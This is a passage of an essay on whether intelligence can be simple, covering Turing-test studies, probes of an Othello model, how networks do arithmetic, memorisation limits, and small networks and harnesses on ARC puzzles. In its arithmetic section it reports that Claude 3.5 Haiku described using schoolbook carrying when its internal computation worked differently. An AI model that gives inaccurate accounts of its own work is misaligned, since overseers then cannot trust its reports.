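Biologists already used the same equation for genes. The weights are the frequencies of a gene's versions in the population, and gᵢ is the advantage that version i gives, averaged over the organisms that carry it. If one of two equally common versions has a constant advantage of 1% per generation, its share grows from 50% to 73% after 100 generations and to more than 99% after 500. Chastain and colleagues showed that, when selection is weak and sex keeps reshuffling the genes, each gene behaves like a player using this algorithm in a game where every player's payoff is the organism's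 fitness. They also showed that the algorithm balances the past performance of a gene's versions against keeping a variety of them.

So natural selection learns in a sense that computer scientists take seriously. But the result also means that a respected learning algorithm does nothing cleverer than natural selection. The algorithm only shifts weight among versions that already exist, and new ones have to come from mutation. The result also gives no reason to think evolution is faster than biologists had assumed, because they were already using the same equation. It supports the view that learning can be simple, but calling natural selection intelligent still requires an argument that this kind of learning is enough for intelligence.

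Yudkowsky says that treating the human brain, natural selection's most impressive product, as evidence of natural selection's own intelligence confuses two levels, like inferring from Deep Blue's victory that its programmers were brilliant at chess. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes many two-level systems, in which a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, trains a much faster learner inside it. Humans also pass on what they learn. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives.

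## Language models: stored answers or general methods

Training a language model is another process that keeps what works. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program feeds it a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word) with the one that follows, and changes every weight slightly to make the right token more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model can hold a conversation. Block's team wrote the replies for Aunt Bertha, but a language model's developers write neither its replies nor a method for producing them. So we need experiments to find out whether it retrieves its answers or works them out.

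### Five minutes with two witnesses

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran Turing's test with a five-minute limit. The interrogator, or judge, saw both conversations on a split screen. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

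They gave the language models one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The other prompt also described a persona, a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts beforehand and kept this one because it worked best. The table shows how often interrogators took the program for the human, where 50% is what guessing would give:

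| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In a later experiment with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona over the real person 59% of the time and Llama 3.1 with the persona 56% of the time. ELIZA's rate fell to 17%.

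The models' success depends so much on the persona that one might credit the people who wrote it. Jones and Bergen reply that every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions, and that a model without any would fail simply because it admits to being an AI. That seems fair, but the basic prompt had already told the models what the goal was. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what this takes.

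The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some picked ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Others judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, and they were right more often than most. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a program seems. Passing it is therefore weak evidence of intelligence in either of Block's two senses.

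The result is still useful here, because a complete table could not have produced it. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's formula, a table of that size could cover every possible conversation only until the interrogator had typed

log₂ (6.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 43 bits

of English, or eight or nine words.

### Blockhead as a null hypothesis

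People who compare language models to tables usually mean something looser than Block's tree, namely that a model stores a huge number of fragments from its training text and stitches them together. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose treating this as a null hypothesis, which means assuming that the model is a Blockhead and checking whether the evidence refutes it. Similarly, animal psychologists try to explain a clever performance as a reflex or simple conditioning before they credit the animal with reasoning.

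There are good reasons to take the hypothesis seriously. GPT-4's training text probably contained trillions of tokens, including conversations by hundreds of millions of people. Neural networks can learn randomly assigned labels for millions of items, even though there is no rule to discover. The New York Times has sued OpenAI over cases where OpenAI's models reproduced long passages word for word. If a model's training text included the questions in an exam, its high score is no better evidence of ability than that of a student who found the answer key.

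Millière and Buckner nevertheless think that language models are more than Blockheads, because they can also blend patterns from the training text into something new. They add that many empiricist philosophers took this kind of flexible copying to be the basis of intelligence. But someone who thinks the models only stitch together pieces of their training text could also describe that as blending. A better test is to ask for answers that the model cannot have stored.

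*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes two such tests. In one, researchers trained a small GPT-type model on millions of games of Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as A4 and E6, without the rules or any picture of the board. The model learned to make legal moves 99.99% of the time. The researchers then retrained it with a quarter of the game tree removed from the data, and tested it on games that included the missing part. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time.

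In the other test, researchers gave a model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had shuffled the names at random. The model might have remembered the codes from its training text, so they also rotated the whole colour space, which gave each code a new name but kept the distances between colours the same. The model scored 36%. These scores aren't impressive, but remembering the usual pairs would not have helped with the rotated ones.

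Some defenders of the table view reply that a language model is a fuzzy table, which finds the nearest stored entry when there is no exact match. Yetman illustrates this with a translator that sorts English words by their pairs of letters and has stored *chaton* as the French for "kitten". Given the new word "kitty", it matches the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" to "kitten" and correctly returns *chaton*. He objects that this is no alternative to his own view, because the stored letter pairs already represent features of the input.

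That makes it rather too easy to have representations. The same translator would render "kitchen" as *chaton*, since "ki", "it" and "en" also occur in "kitten". It generalises to words it hasn't stored, but it does so by matching letter pairs, which have little to do with what the words mean. So which features of a question a model uses is more important than whether it can answer new questions at all.

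### Changing a square on the board

Yetman thinks behaviour alone can't show whether a language model uses stored answers or general methods. In his example, Maha is driving home from work by her usual route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is now, but she arrives home with them. She may have used a map, tried every street until she found the school, or turned right at every corner in a town where that happens to work. Exhaustive search and lucky rules of thumb can both produce the right result, so one has to examine the model's internal workings.

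He proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something, such as a square on the Othello board. The state must carry information about the square, in a form the system can use. Using that information must make reliable play possible, and the state must help cause the moves.

Researchers can check for the information by training a probe, a small network that predicts what is on the board from the model's internal activity alone. In the Othello model, a very simple probe could identify whether a square was empty, belonged to the player about to move, or belonged to the opponent. However, a successful probe may have detected something other than the information researchers were looking for. In another model, probes seemed to detect whether a statement was true, but many failed badly on negated versions of the same statements, presumably because they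 had picked up a feature that usually goes with truth.

Researchers therefore altered the Othello model's internal activity so that the probe classified one of the opponent's pieces as the player's. The model then predicted moves that fitted the altered board, although the list of moves it had received had not changed.

McDermott's lamp table would fail this test. His compiler had removed the bit that recorded whether the lamp was on, so the only way to change the table's later answers was to rewrite its rows or tamper with the record of inputs. The Othello model has an equivalent of that bit, or of the carried 4 in long multiplication, but doesn't always rely on it. Late in a game, when nearly every empty square is a legal move, the model often selects a move before it has computed the state of the board. Yetman concludes only that language models don't always act as look-up tables, and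 accepts that they sometimes do.

### How networks add

Arithmetic makes it easier to tell a table from a rule, and researchers have found networks that use one, the other, or a mixture. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small transformer that switched from a table to a rule during training. Its task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got these right and did badly on the rest, as a table would. After many more passes through the same sums, it got the rest right as well.

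When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles. It did so with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is a multiple of 2π/113, so the angle returns to its starting point after 113 steps. The formula works for every pair, so the network doesn't need to store each sum. The change was also less sudden than it looked. The trigonometric method had been growing for a long time while the network still relied on memorised answers, which disappeared last.

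Ordinary language models are messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four of them complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =". To find which parts of a model mattered, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different sum and measured how the answer changed. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, those parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these prompts. In each of the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of them, were enough.

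Most of these neurons follow crude rules. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Suppose that another raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number whose score all three raise is 158, the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule that a person could recognise, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

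"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models neither memorise the sums nor use a proper algorithm. There are 501,501 ways to add two whole numbers without exceeding 1,000, and the analysis covers 3,200 neurons for each operation, far too few to store one sum each. The neurons' rules don't amount to long addition either, because a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with larger numbers, whereas long addition works for numbers of any length.

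Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports a neater split between two methods in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the answer is in the low nineties. The other uses a small table to look up the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. That description was wrong, which is another reason to examine the model's internal computation.

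Both studies concern answers that a model gives in one step, without writing out its working. They suggest that a method can be part table and part rule. Levesque's pamphlet also contains a table, and a person who follows it is still adding. The more the rest of a method can do with its table, the more general the method is. By that standard, the transformer that learned to add angles has a general method for its small task, while the bag of heuristics falls between a look-up table and a general method.

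### Less than one bit for every 500 tokens

The size of a language model also limits how much it can have stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training models on random strings. Such strings have no pattern, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The amount a model has stored is the number of bits saved by using it to reconstruct the strings. With more training strings, this saving grew until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.5 to 3.8.

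The number of bits a language model can store per parameter depends on the model and on what it has to store. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) finds about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to another family of transformers and finds only 0.78. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4.

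Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or less than one bit for every 500 tokens, so it can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of its training data.

But a tiny fraction of 15 trillion tokens can still be a lot of text. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters can store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Models are also more likely to memorise text that occurs often, as the answers to famous exam questions do. So the limit rules out memorising everything, but we can't use it to tell whether a model retrieved a particular answer.

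Even an exact answer needn't come from memory. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly writes out the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰, which it may have seen in training or calculated. They therefore exclude from their measure of memorisation whatever a larger model, trained on much more text, could also predict. When they trained models on increasing amounts of real text, memorisation rose until the models reached capacity, then fell as they began to learn patterns that also helped them predict text they hadn't seen.

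The writer Ted Chiang has compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of all the text on the web. JPEG compresses pictures by throwing away detail, and Chiang thinks the blurring makes a model's output look like original thought when it is only a poor copy. Yetman answers that compression is one way to arrive at representations. The network that learned to add angles supports his view, because a formula that gives every sum takes much less space than a list of them. But compression doesn't guarantee that a model has found the right patterns, since the bag of heuristics is also a compressed version of the addition table.

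### Problems without a known answer

A test can rule out stored answers by using questions that nobody has answered. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about them, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and he considered especially difficult and interesting. Epoch AI, a research organisation, turned them into a test. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

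In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. In further attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved, many of them in a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had published that month.

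Astra can't have looked these solutions up, because there were none to find. It wasn't just lucky with the counterexample either, since it disproved that conjecture in all six attempts. Blind search is no better an explanation, even though Lean's short test for success makes an exhaustive search easy to state. With an alphabet of 64 characters, there are about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ possible texts of 1,000 characters. However many of them are valid proofs, $300 buys only enough computing to check a negligible fraction of the texts.

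The remaining explanation is that the models have some way of choosing promising steps, which may depend heavily on stored knowledge. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a solution to an open problem needn't contain an important new idea. It may combine known techniques in a new way, or slightly change an old method in a way that everyone had missed. The models also had an offline library of 476,000 mathematical papers. But human mathematicians also combine known techniques and use libraries, and we would hardly accuse one who had settled one of these conjectures this way of parroting.

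Block expected a machine with intelligence of its own to find answers its makers had never considered, and Astra's counterexample is such an answer. This doesn't show that Astra has the "richness" of processing that Block also wanted, but comparing Astra to a jukebox is no longer plausible.

We can learn much less from the 66 failures in the main run. Mathematicians have studied most of these problems extensively, and very few people would count as intelligent if they had to solve one. Lean also makes the task harder. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's conjectures with an 18-page proof, but a version that Lean could check was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

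### A short recipe and billions of weights

Anyone who now accepts that a language model is intelligent might conclude that intelligence is simple, because the training procedure is. Its central rule fits on one line:

new weights = old weights − s × gradient of (−log₂ p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, and s is a small number that sets the size of the correction. The gradient lists, for each weight, how quickly the error would grow if that weight increased. A programmer can write a minimal version of the procedure, including the network, in a few hundred lines. The software that spreads the work over thousands of processors is much longer, but most of it just makes the same calculation faster.

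The trained model is a different object, and it is simple in only one sense of the word:

| | Training procedure, without its text | Trained model with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism to state | predict, compare, adjust | multiply and add, using the weights |
| Size as built | some kilobytes of code | 16 gigabytes, at 16 bits per weight |
| Kolmogorov complexity | a few kilobytes | probably billions of bits |
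| Running cost | trillions of predictions, with a correction after each batch | one pass through the network per token |

The figure for the model's Kolmogorov complexity may look too high, since a short procedure produced the weights, just as two lines of code produced the table of ten-digit products. But the inputs to that table were just the numbers in order, and it takes almost no information to list those. A training program also needs its text, and the random numbers from which it starts:

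K(weights) ≤ length of the program + K(text) + K(starting numbers) + c

A short formula can generate the starting numbers, but nobody knows a short program that generates trillions of words by human authors, including the names and dates. If a model has memorised a billion bits of such accidental detail, no description of the model can be much shorter than a billion bits.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that search and learning, two general methods, had beaten these programs in the long run by using more computing power. His argument supports the view that a simple procedure can produce abilities in many domains, and language models are better evidence for this view than anything Sutton had in 2019. But he called the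 contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and gave this as a reason for letting machines discover those contents, since people would never manage to write them down.

Language models therefore don't establish the existence claim, that some intelligent system has a short specification. The system that converses and proves theorems is the trained one, and its specification is long. Before it has read any text, the learner can't do any of the things for which people call language models intelligent, so counting only the learner, as eli_sennesh left AIXI's reward out of the algorithm, doesn't establish the claim either. Hutter's warning about cheating with AIXI's input applies here too. The critic asked in 2014 where the reward comes from, and the answer was human brains. The training text also comes from human brains, in this case hundreds of millions of them.

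The training procedure also counts against the sufficiency claim. It is a short optimiser that works on text, pictures and board games, and companies run it with enormous computing power. Yet hardly anyone would call the rule for adjusting the weights intelligent, even if they would call the model it produces intelligent. In this respect the rule resembles natural selection, which produced brains although it has no brain itself.

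The facts support a more modest claim, that people can produce a very capable system from a short recipe without understanding how the result works. The practical worry in the 2014 thread required only this claim. If people can build dangerous machines through engineering alone, it matters little that the finished weights fill 16 gigabytes.

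## Small networks and the ARC puzzles

A trained language model is a poor example of a simple intelligent system, because its weights hold so much of what people have written. Some far smaller networks, trained without any text, solve puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure intelligence. One of them has 76,000 parameters and is trained only on the puzzle it is solving. If solving such puzzles takes intelligence, this network might be an example that supports the existence claim.

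### What the skill cost

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a system's skill at a task proves little about its intelligence until we know how the system acquired that skill. Developers can write the answers in, as when an engineer builds a chatbot by specifying a reply to every query. Chollet thinks that "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's", and Block says the same about his programmers. Developers can also supply so much training data that every new case resembles a stored one. Given enough recorded situations, a table that returns the answer to the nearest stored case could master any video game.

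Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Each task in some chosen range contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's score, and the score is the average over all the tasks. Value is how much we care about the task. The last three quantities are fractions of the Kolmogorov complexity of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the part of that information which the system has at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing when one combines the system's starting state with the shortest program that fits the training cases.

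Suppose the shortest good program takes 1,000 bits. A learner starts with 200, gets 300 from its training, and has to bridge a gap of 500. If skill and value are both set to 1 and each amount is divided by 1,000, it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. A slower learner that needs 800 bits of experience to bridge the same gap scores 0.5. A complete look-up table starts with everything it needs, so its generalisation difficulty is 0 and it scores 0, however well it performs. The light switch that scored highly on Yudkowsky's efficiency ratio also gets 0, because none of the situations it handles are new.

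This excludes tables without mentioning their size, but it has some odd consequences. Teaching a system to do a task in advance lowers its score on that task. Chollet also attributes intelligence only to the learner, not to the program it produces, so a trained network that no longer learns would have skill but no intelligence. His formula ignores computation too, so a learner's score wouldn't drop if it took a billion years over each task, though he mentions time and energy as possible additions. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet says he isn't offering the one true definition.

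### A grid of nine boxes

Nobody can calculate this score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Chollet therefore built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It had 1,000 puzzles, 400 for practice and 600 for evaluation, and he kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets one more first grid and has to produce the second, with every cell right. The puzzles need no language, only ideas that Chollet believes people are born with, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

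In one puzzle, two horizontal and two vertical light-blue lines divide a black grid into nine boxes. In the second grid of each pair, the middle box is magenta, the top one red, the bottom one blue, the left one yellow and the right one green, while the corners stay black. Most people see the rule within moments. Copying an earlier answer would fail because the lines are in different places each time.

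A table of answers is useless for puzzles that neither the solver nor its developers have seen. But an ARC score is only the percentage of puzzles solved, so it measures skill. ARC relies on the novelty of its puzzles to stop developers from producing that skill through task-specific knowledge or training data, and Chollet warned that the test might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

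### CompressARC

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with random weights and trains only on that puzzle. The idea comes from Solomonoff's method of prediction. Of all the programs that print the whole puzzle with any answer in the missing grid, the shortest will probably print the correct answer.

Searching through all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu fix the program's form. It feeds a set of numbers, z, into a neural network, which gives a probability for each colour in each cell. The program then corrects the network's mistakes. Training adjusts z and the weights to reduce

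L = bits needed to specify z + bits needed to correct the known grids

The missing grid doesn't count towards L. Its colours are whatever the network produces while encoding the other grids compactly. Each puzzle takes 2,000 training steps, or about 20 minutes.

On the puzzle with nine boxes, the network's answer had light-blue lines in the right places after 50 steps. After 200 it had patches of colour that stopped at the lines, and after 350 the side boxes had the right colours. When Liao and Gu examined z at the end, only 4 of its 18 parts still contained information. Their contents included the positions of the lines in each grid and a small table matching four colours to four directions. The network had separated the rule from the details of each example, and like Levesque's pamphlet it combined a small table with a general way of using it. This run was lucky, because in some others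 the network lost one of those four parts and usually failed to find the answer.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, with two guesses at each. A more conventional network that also trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75%.

Most of the difference presumably comes from the design of the network. It treats all colours alike and, with a few exceptions, all directions too, so its weights can't record that red belongs at the top. That fact has to go into z, where every bit is counted. Liao and Gu also built in operations that suit the puzzles, such as shifting a picture by one cell, and used the practice puzzles to help choose them. Chollet recommends building in basic knowledge of objects and geometry, but his formula would still count it as priors. The choice of operations also limits the network, which can continue a pattern for a short distance, for example, but not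 a long one.

It is less clear that CompressARC compresses the puzzles. Liao and Gu assume that z and the corrections make up most of the program's length, so L leaves out the weights and penalises only the information that the weights can't store. But a puzzle of typical size fits into about 2,300 bits as a plain list of colours, and 76,000 weights would take far more than that even at one bit each, so the finished program would probably be much longer than the list.

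CompressARC also exposes a problem in Chollet's formula, which gives a puzzle a generalisation difficulty of 0 whenever the shortest rule that fits the examples also solves the test. Somebody who worked out the rule for the nine boxes from two examples might then earn no credit for it, which hardly anyone would accept. Chollet reasonably argues that the simplest rule for past cases often fails on new ones. In his example, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The rule "positive numbers are true" fits both, but it gets −0.1 wrong if that is also "true". A program that stores the two cases and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

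### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, gets higher scores with a larger network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It has about 7 million parameters in only two layers, and it uses them again and again. Given a puzzle x, it keeps a draft answer y and some working notes z, and improves them like this:

```
repeat 6 times:  z = net(x, y, z)
y = net(y, z)
```

The model goes through this three times in each round of improvement, for up to 16 rounds. Each round is equivalent to passing through 42 layers, although the network has only two. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, doubling the number of layers and halving the repetitions cut the score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise too much when there is little data, but has no theory to explain it. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs Chollet's test, gave the paper first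 place in its 2025 awards.

TRM solved 44.6% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025. The table sets these scores beside those of some large models:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | not reported |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
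| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

For a network this small to beat DeepSeek R1 is remarkable, but the two were tested under different conditions. A language model reads the puzzle once and answers. TRM trained for about three days on 960 puzzles, including the worked examples, but not the answers, from the test puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau also made 1,000 variants of each puzzle by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and shifting it. Chollet had tried to choose puzzles that wouldn't lend themselves to this.

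The figure of 7 million parameters also leaves something out. TRM has a separate list of 512 adjustable numbers for every variant of every puzzle, which it reads along with the grid. If each puzzle has its full 1,000 variants, that makes

960 × 1,000 × 512 ≈ 490 million

numbers, or seventy times as many as the network itself. They form a look-up table, with the puzzle's identity as the key.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested how much a trained TRM depends on this table. When the model received the same grids with a blank or random key instead of the right one, its accuracy fell to zero. The paper suggests that each key selects a behaviour for one puzzle, which the small network then carries out. It also found that voting over 1,000 variants added nearly 11 percentage points to the accuracy of a single guess, and that most of the improvement came in the first round.

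ARC Prize had already found something similar in TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and two networks that work at different speeds. Its study, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, traced most of the score to learning the particular puzzles in the test. HRM solved about 40% of the public puzzles after training on both sets, and still solved 31% when trained on the evaluation puzzles alone. The two speeds, which HRM's designers had modelled on the brain, made little difference. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*.

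TRM is still not a look-up table in Block's sense. Nobody gave it the answers, so it can't retrieve them, and its keys hold something it has learned from a puzzle's examples. But it learns slowly, by training, and can do nothing with a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle too.

### Broad recipes and narrow solvers

CompressARC comes closer to satisfying the existence claim than a language model does. Before it is given a puzzle, it consists only of its code and some random numbers, which a short formula can generate. It stores no human writing, and it solves puzzles without being given their solutions. If solving them is enough for intelligence, then some intelligent system has a short specification.

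But it isn't a cross-domain optimiser. It accepts only small coloured grids, and it can't play chess, hold a conversation or even continue a sequence of numbers unless somebody redesigns it. ARC's puzzles vary a great deal, but methods that few people would call intelligent can solve many of them. Liao and Gu's comparison of methods includes a brute-force search through possible rules, which involved no learning and solved 40% of the private puzzles, although that was a different set from theirs.

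TRM's training recipe handles more kinds of puzzle than any single network it produces. With some changes, the same few lines of code work for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, but Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each. The design that did best at Sudoku failed on every maze. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), a later study of HRM, raised HRM's Sudoku score from 54.5% to 96.9% by combining several improvements, but getting better at Sudoku does not make a network more general. Most of the recipe's breadth comes from the people who adapt it to each task.

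### Larger models and newer tests

Large models have since scored far higher than these small systems. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and OpenAI reports 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for its own GPT-6 Astra. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, which tightly limited computing, scored 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize put its cost at $0.20 per puzzle.

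ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the still grids with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Scoring depends on how many actions this takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

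If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 50 gets 4%. Later levels count more, and thinking between actions does not lower the score. The Decoder described the human benchmark as the second-best of ten first-time players, while ARC Prize used the median of the people who finished the level in its September analysis of Astra.

This is closer to Chollet's definition than the first two versions, because the number of actions measures how much experience of the game a player needed. It still doesn't measure priors. A model's training may have included thousands of similar games, and the score would be the same as if it had seen none.

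At the release, the best model scored 0.37%, or 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its figures in April. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with one set of software around the model and 99.9% with another.

Such software is called a harness, and it determines what a model can carry over from one action to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats all companies' models alike and passes on only the notes the model chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories instead of dropping them. The choice of harness affects Astra's score more than how long it reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning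 switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best score on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had objected to the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. Chollet replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that general settings available to every customer are fair, but that software containing knowledge of the test is not. This distinction seems right. A person who forgot all their reasoning after every move would also do badly, and a memory that works for any task doesn't contain answers to this test. But with a harness built for particular games, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't, so the skill came from the designers.

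With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but it was much less efficient in other ways. That run cost $17,332, while ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain for a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents. Astra had also been trained on an enormous amount of human writing. This might greatly lower its score by Chollet's formula, but nobody can work out how much of that writing was relevant to the games.

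Some evidence also suggests that training for this kind of game explains part of the recent progress. Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar games, since ARC-AGI-3's format was public by then. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results don't show what Anthropic trained Opus 5 on, and they aren't evidence about Astra.

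OpenAI says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". An EconoTimes report on 28 October 2026 still gives the September scores and notes that OpenAI highlighted the higher one. The claim is fair for the Provider Adapter score, which is close to the maximum, but not for the Standard harness score. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", meaning a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It had said at the release that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people have to learn. ARC Prize is already considering what its next test should measure, and critics may well ask whether a new test moves the standard.

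## When it is fair to change the definition of intelligence

Critics often accuse people of moving the goalposts when they propose a harder test after machines have passed the old one. Some sceptics make the opposite charge, that theorists define intelligence as optimisation because their theory describes optimisers. Each side also suspects the other of changing what "simple" means. There are documented examples of all three accusations, though some are weaker than they first appear.

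### Goalposts and first definitions

The sceptics' alleged habit is called the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, thought it an "odd paradox" that other fields soon absorbed the AI programs that worked, leaving AI researchers with only the failures. People usually quote the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but according to Packt's *always one step ahead*, he said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

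The first wording is about the name of a research field, while Tesler's own is about people changing their minds about intelligence itself. A*, a route-finding method, fits the first well, because it was a novel AI technique in the 1960s and is now an ordinary search algorithm. The online notebook *Artificial Intelligence* gives an example closer to Tesler's wording. Everyone now has a phone that plans complicated routes, and nobody regards it as a mind.

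In 2009 a LessWrong commenter complained that people had once considered factoring large numbers, and later chess, to be the height of intelligence, but changed their minds about each as soon as computers did it well. Someone else asked for evidence that anybody in 1859 had thought this about factoring. The commenter replied that people in the street would still admire a person who could factor 9,991. Another participant suggested that we call things intelligent when they seem alive to us, and stop once we understand the mechanism. If so, no machine we understand could count as intelligent, and we might have to stop calling ourselves intelligent if we came to understand our own brains.

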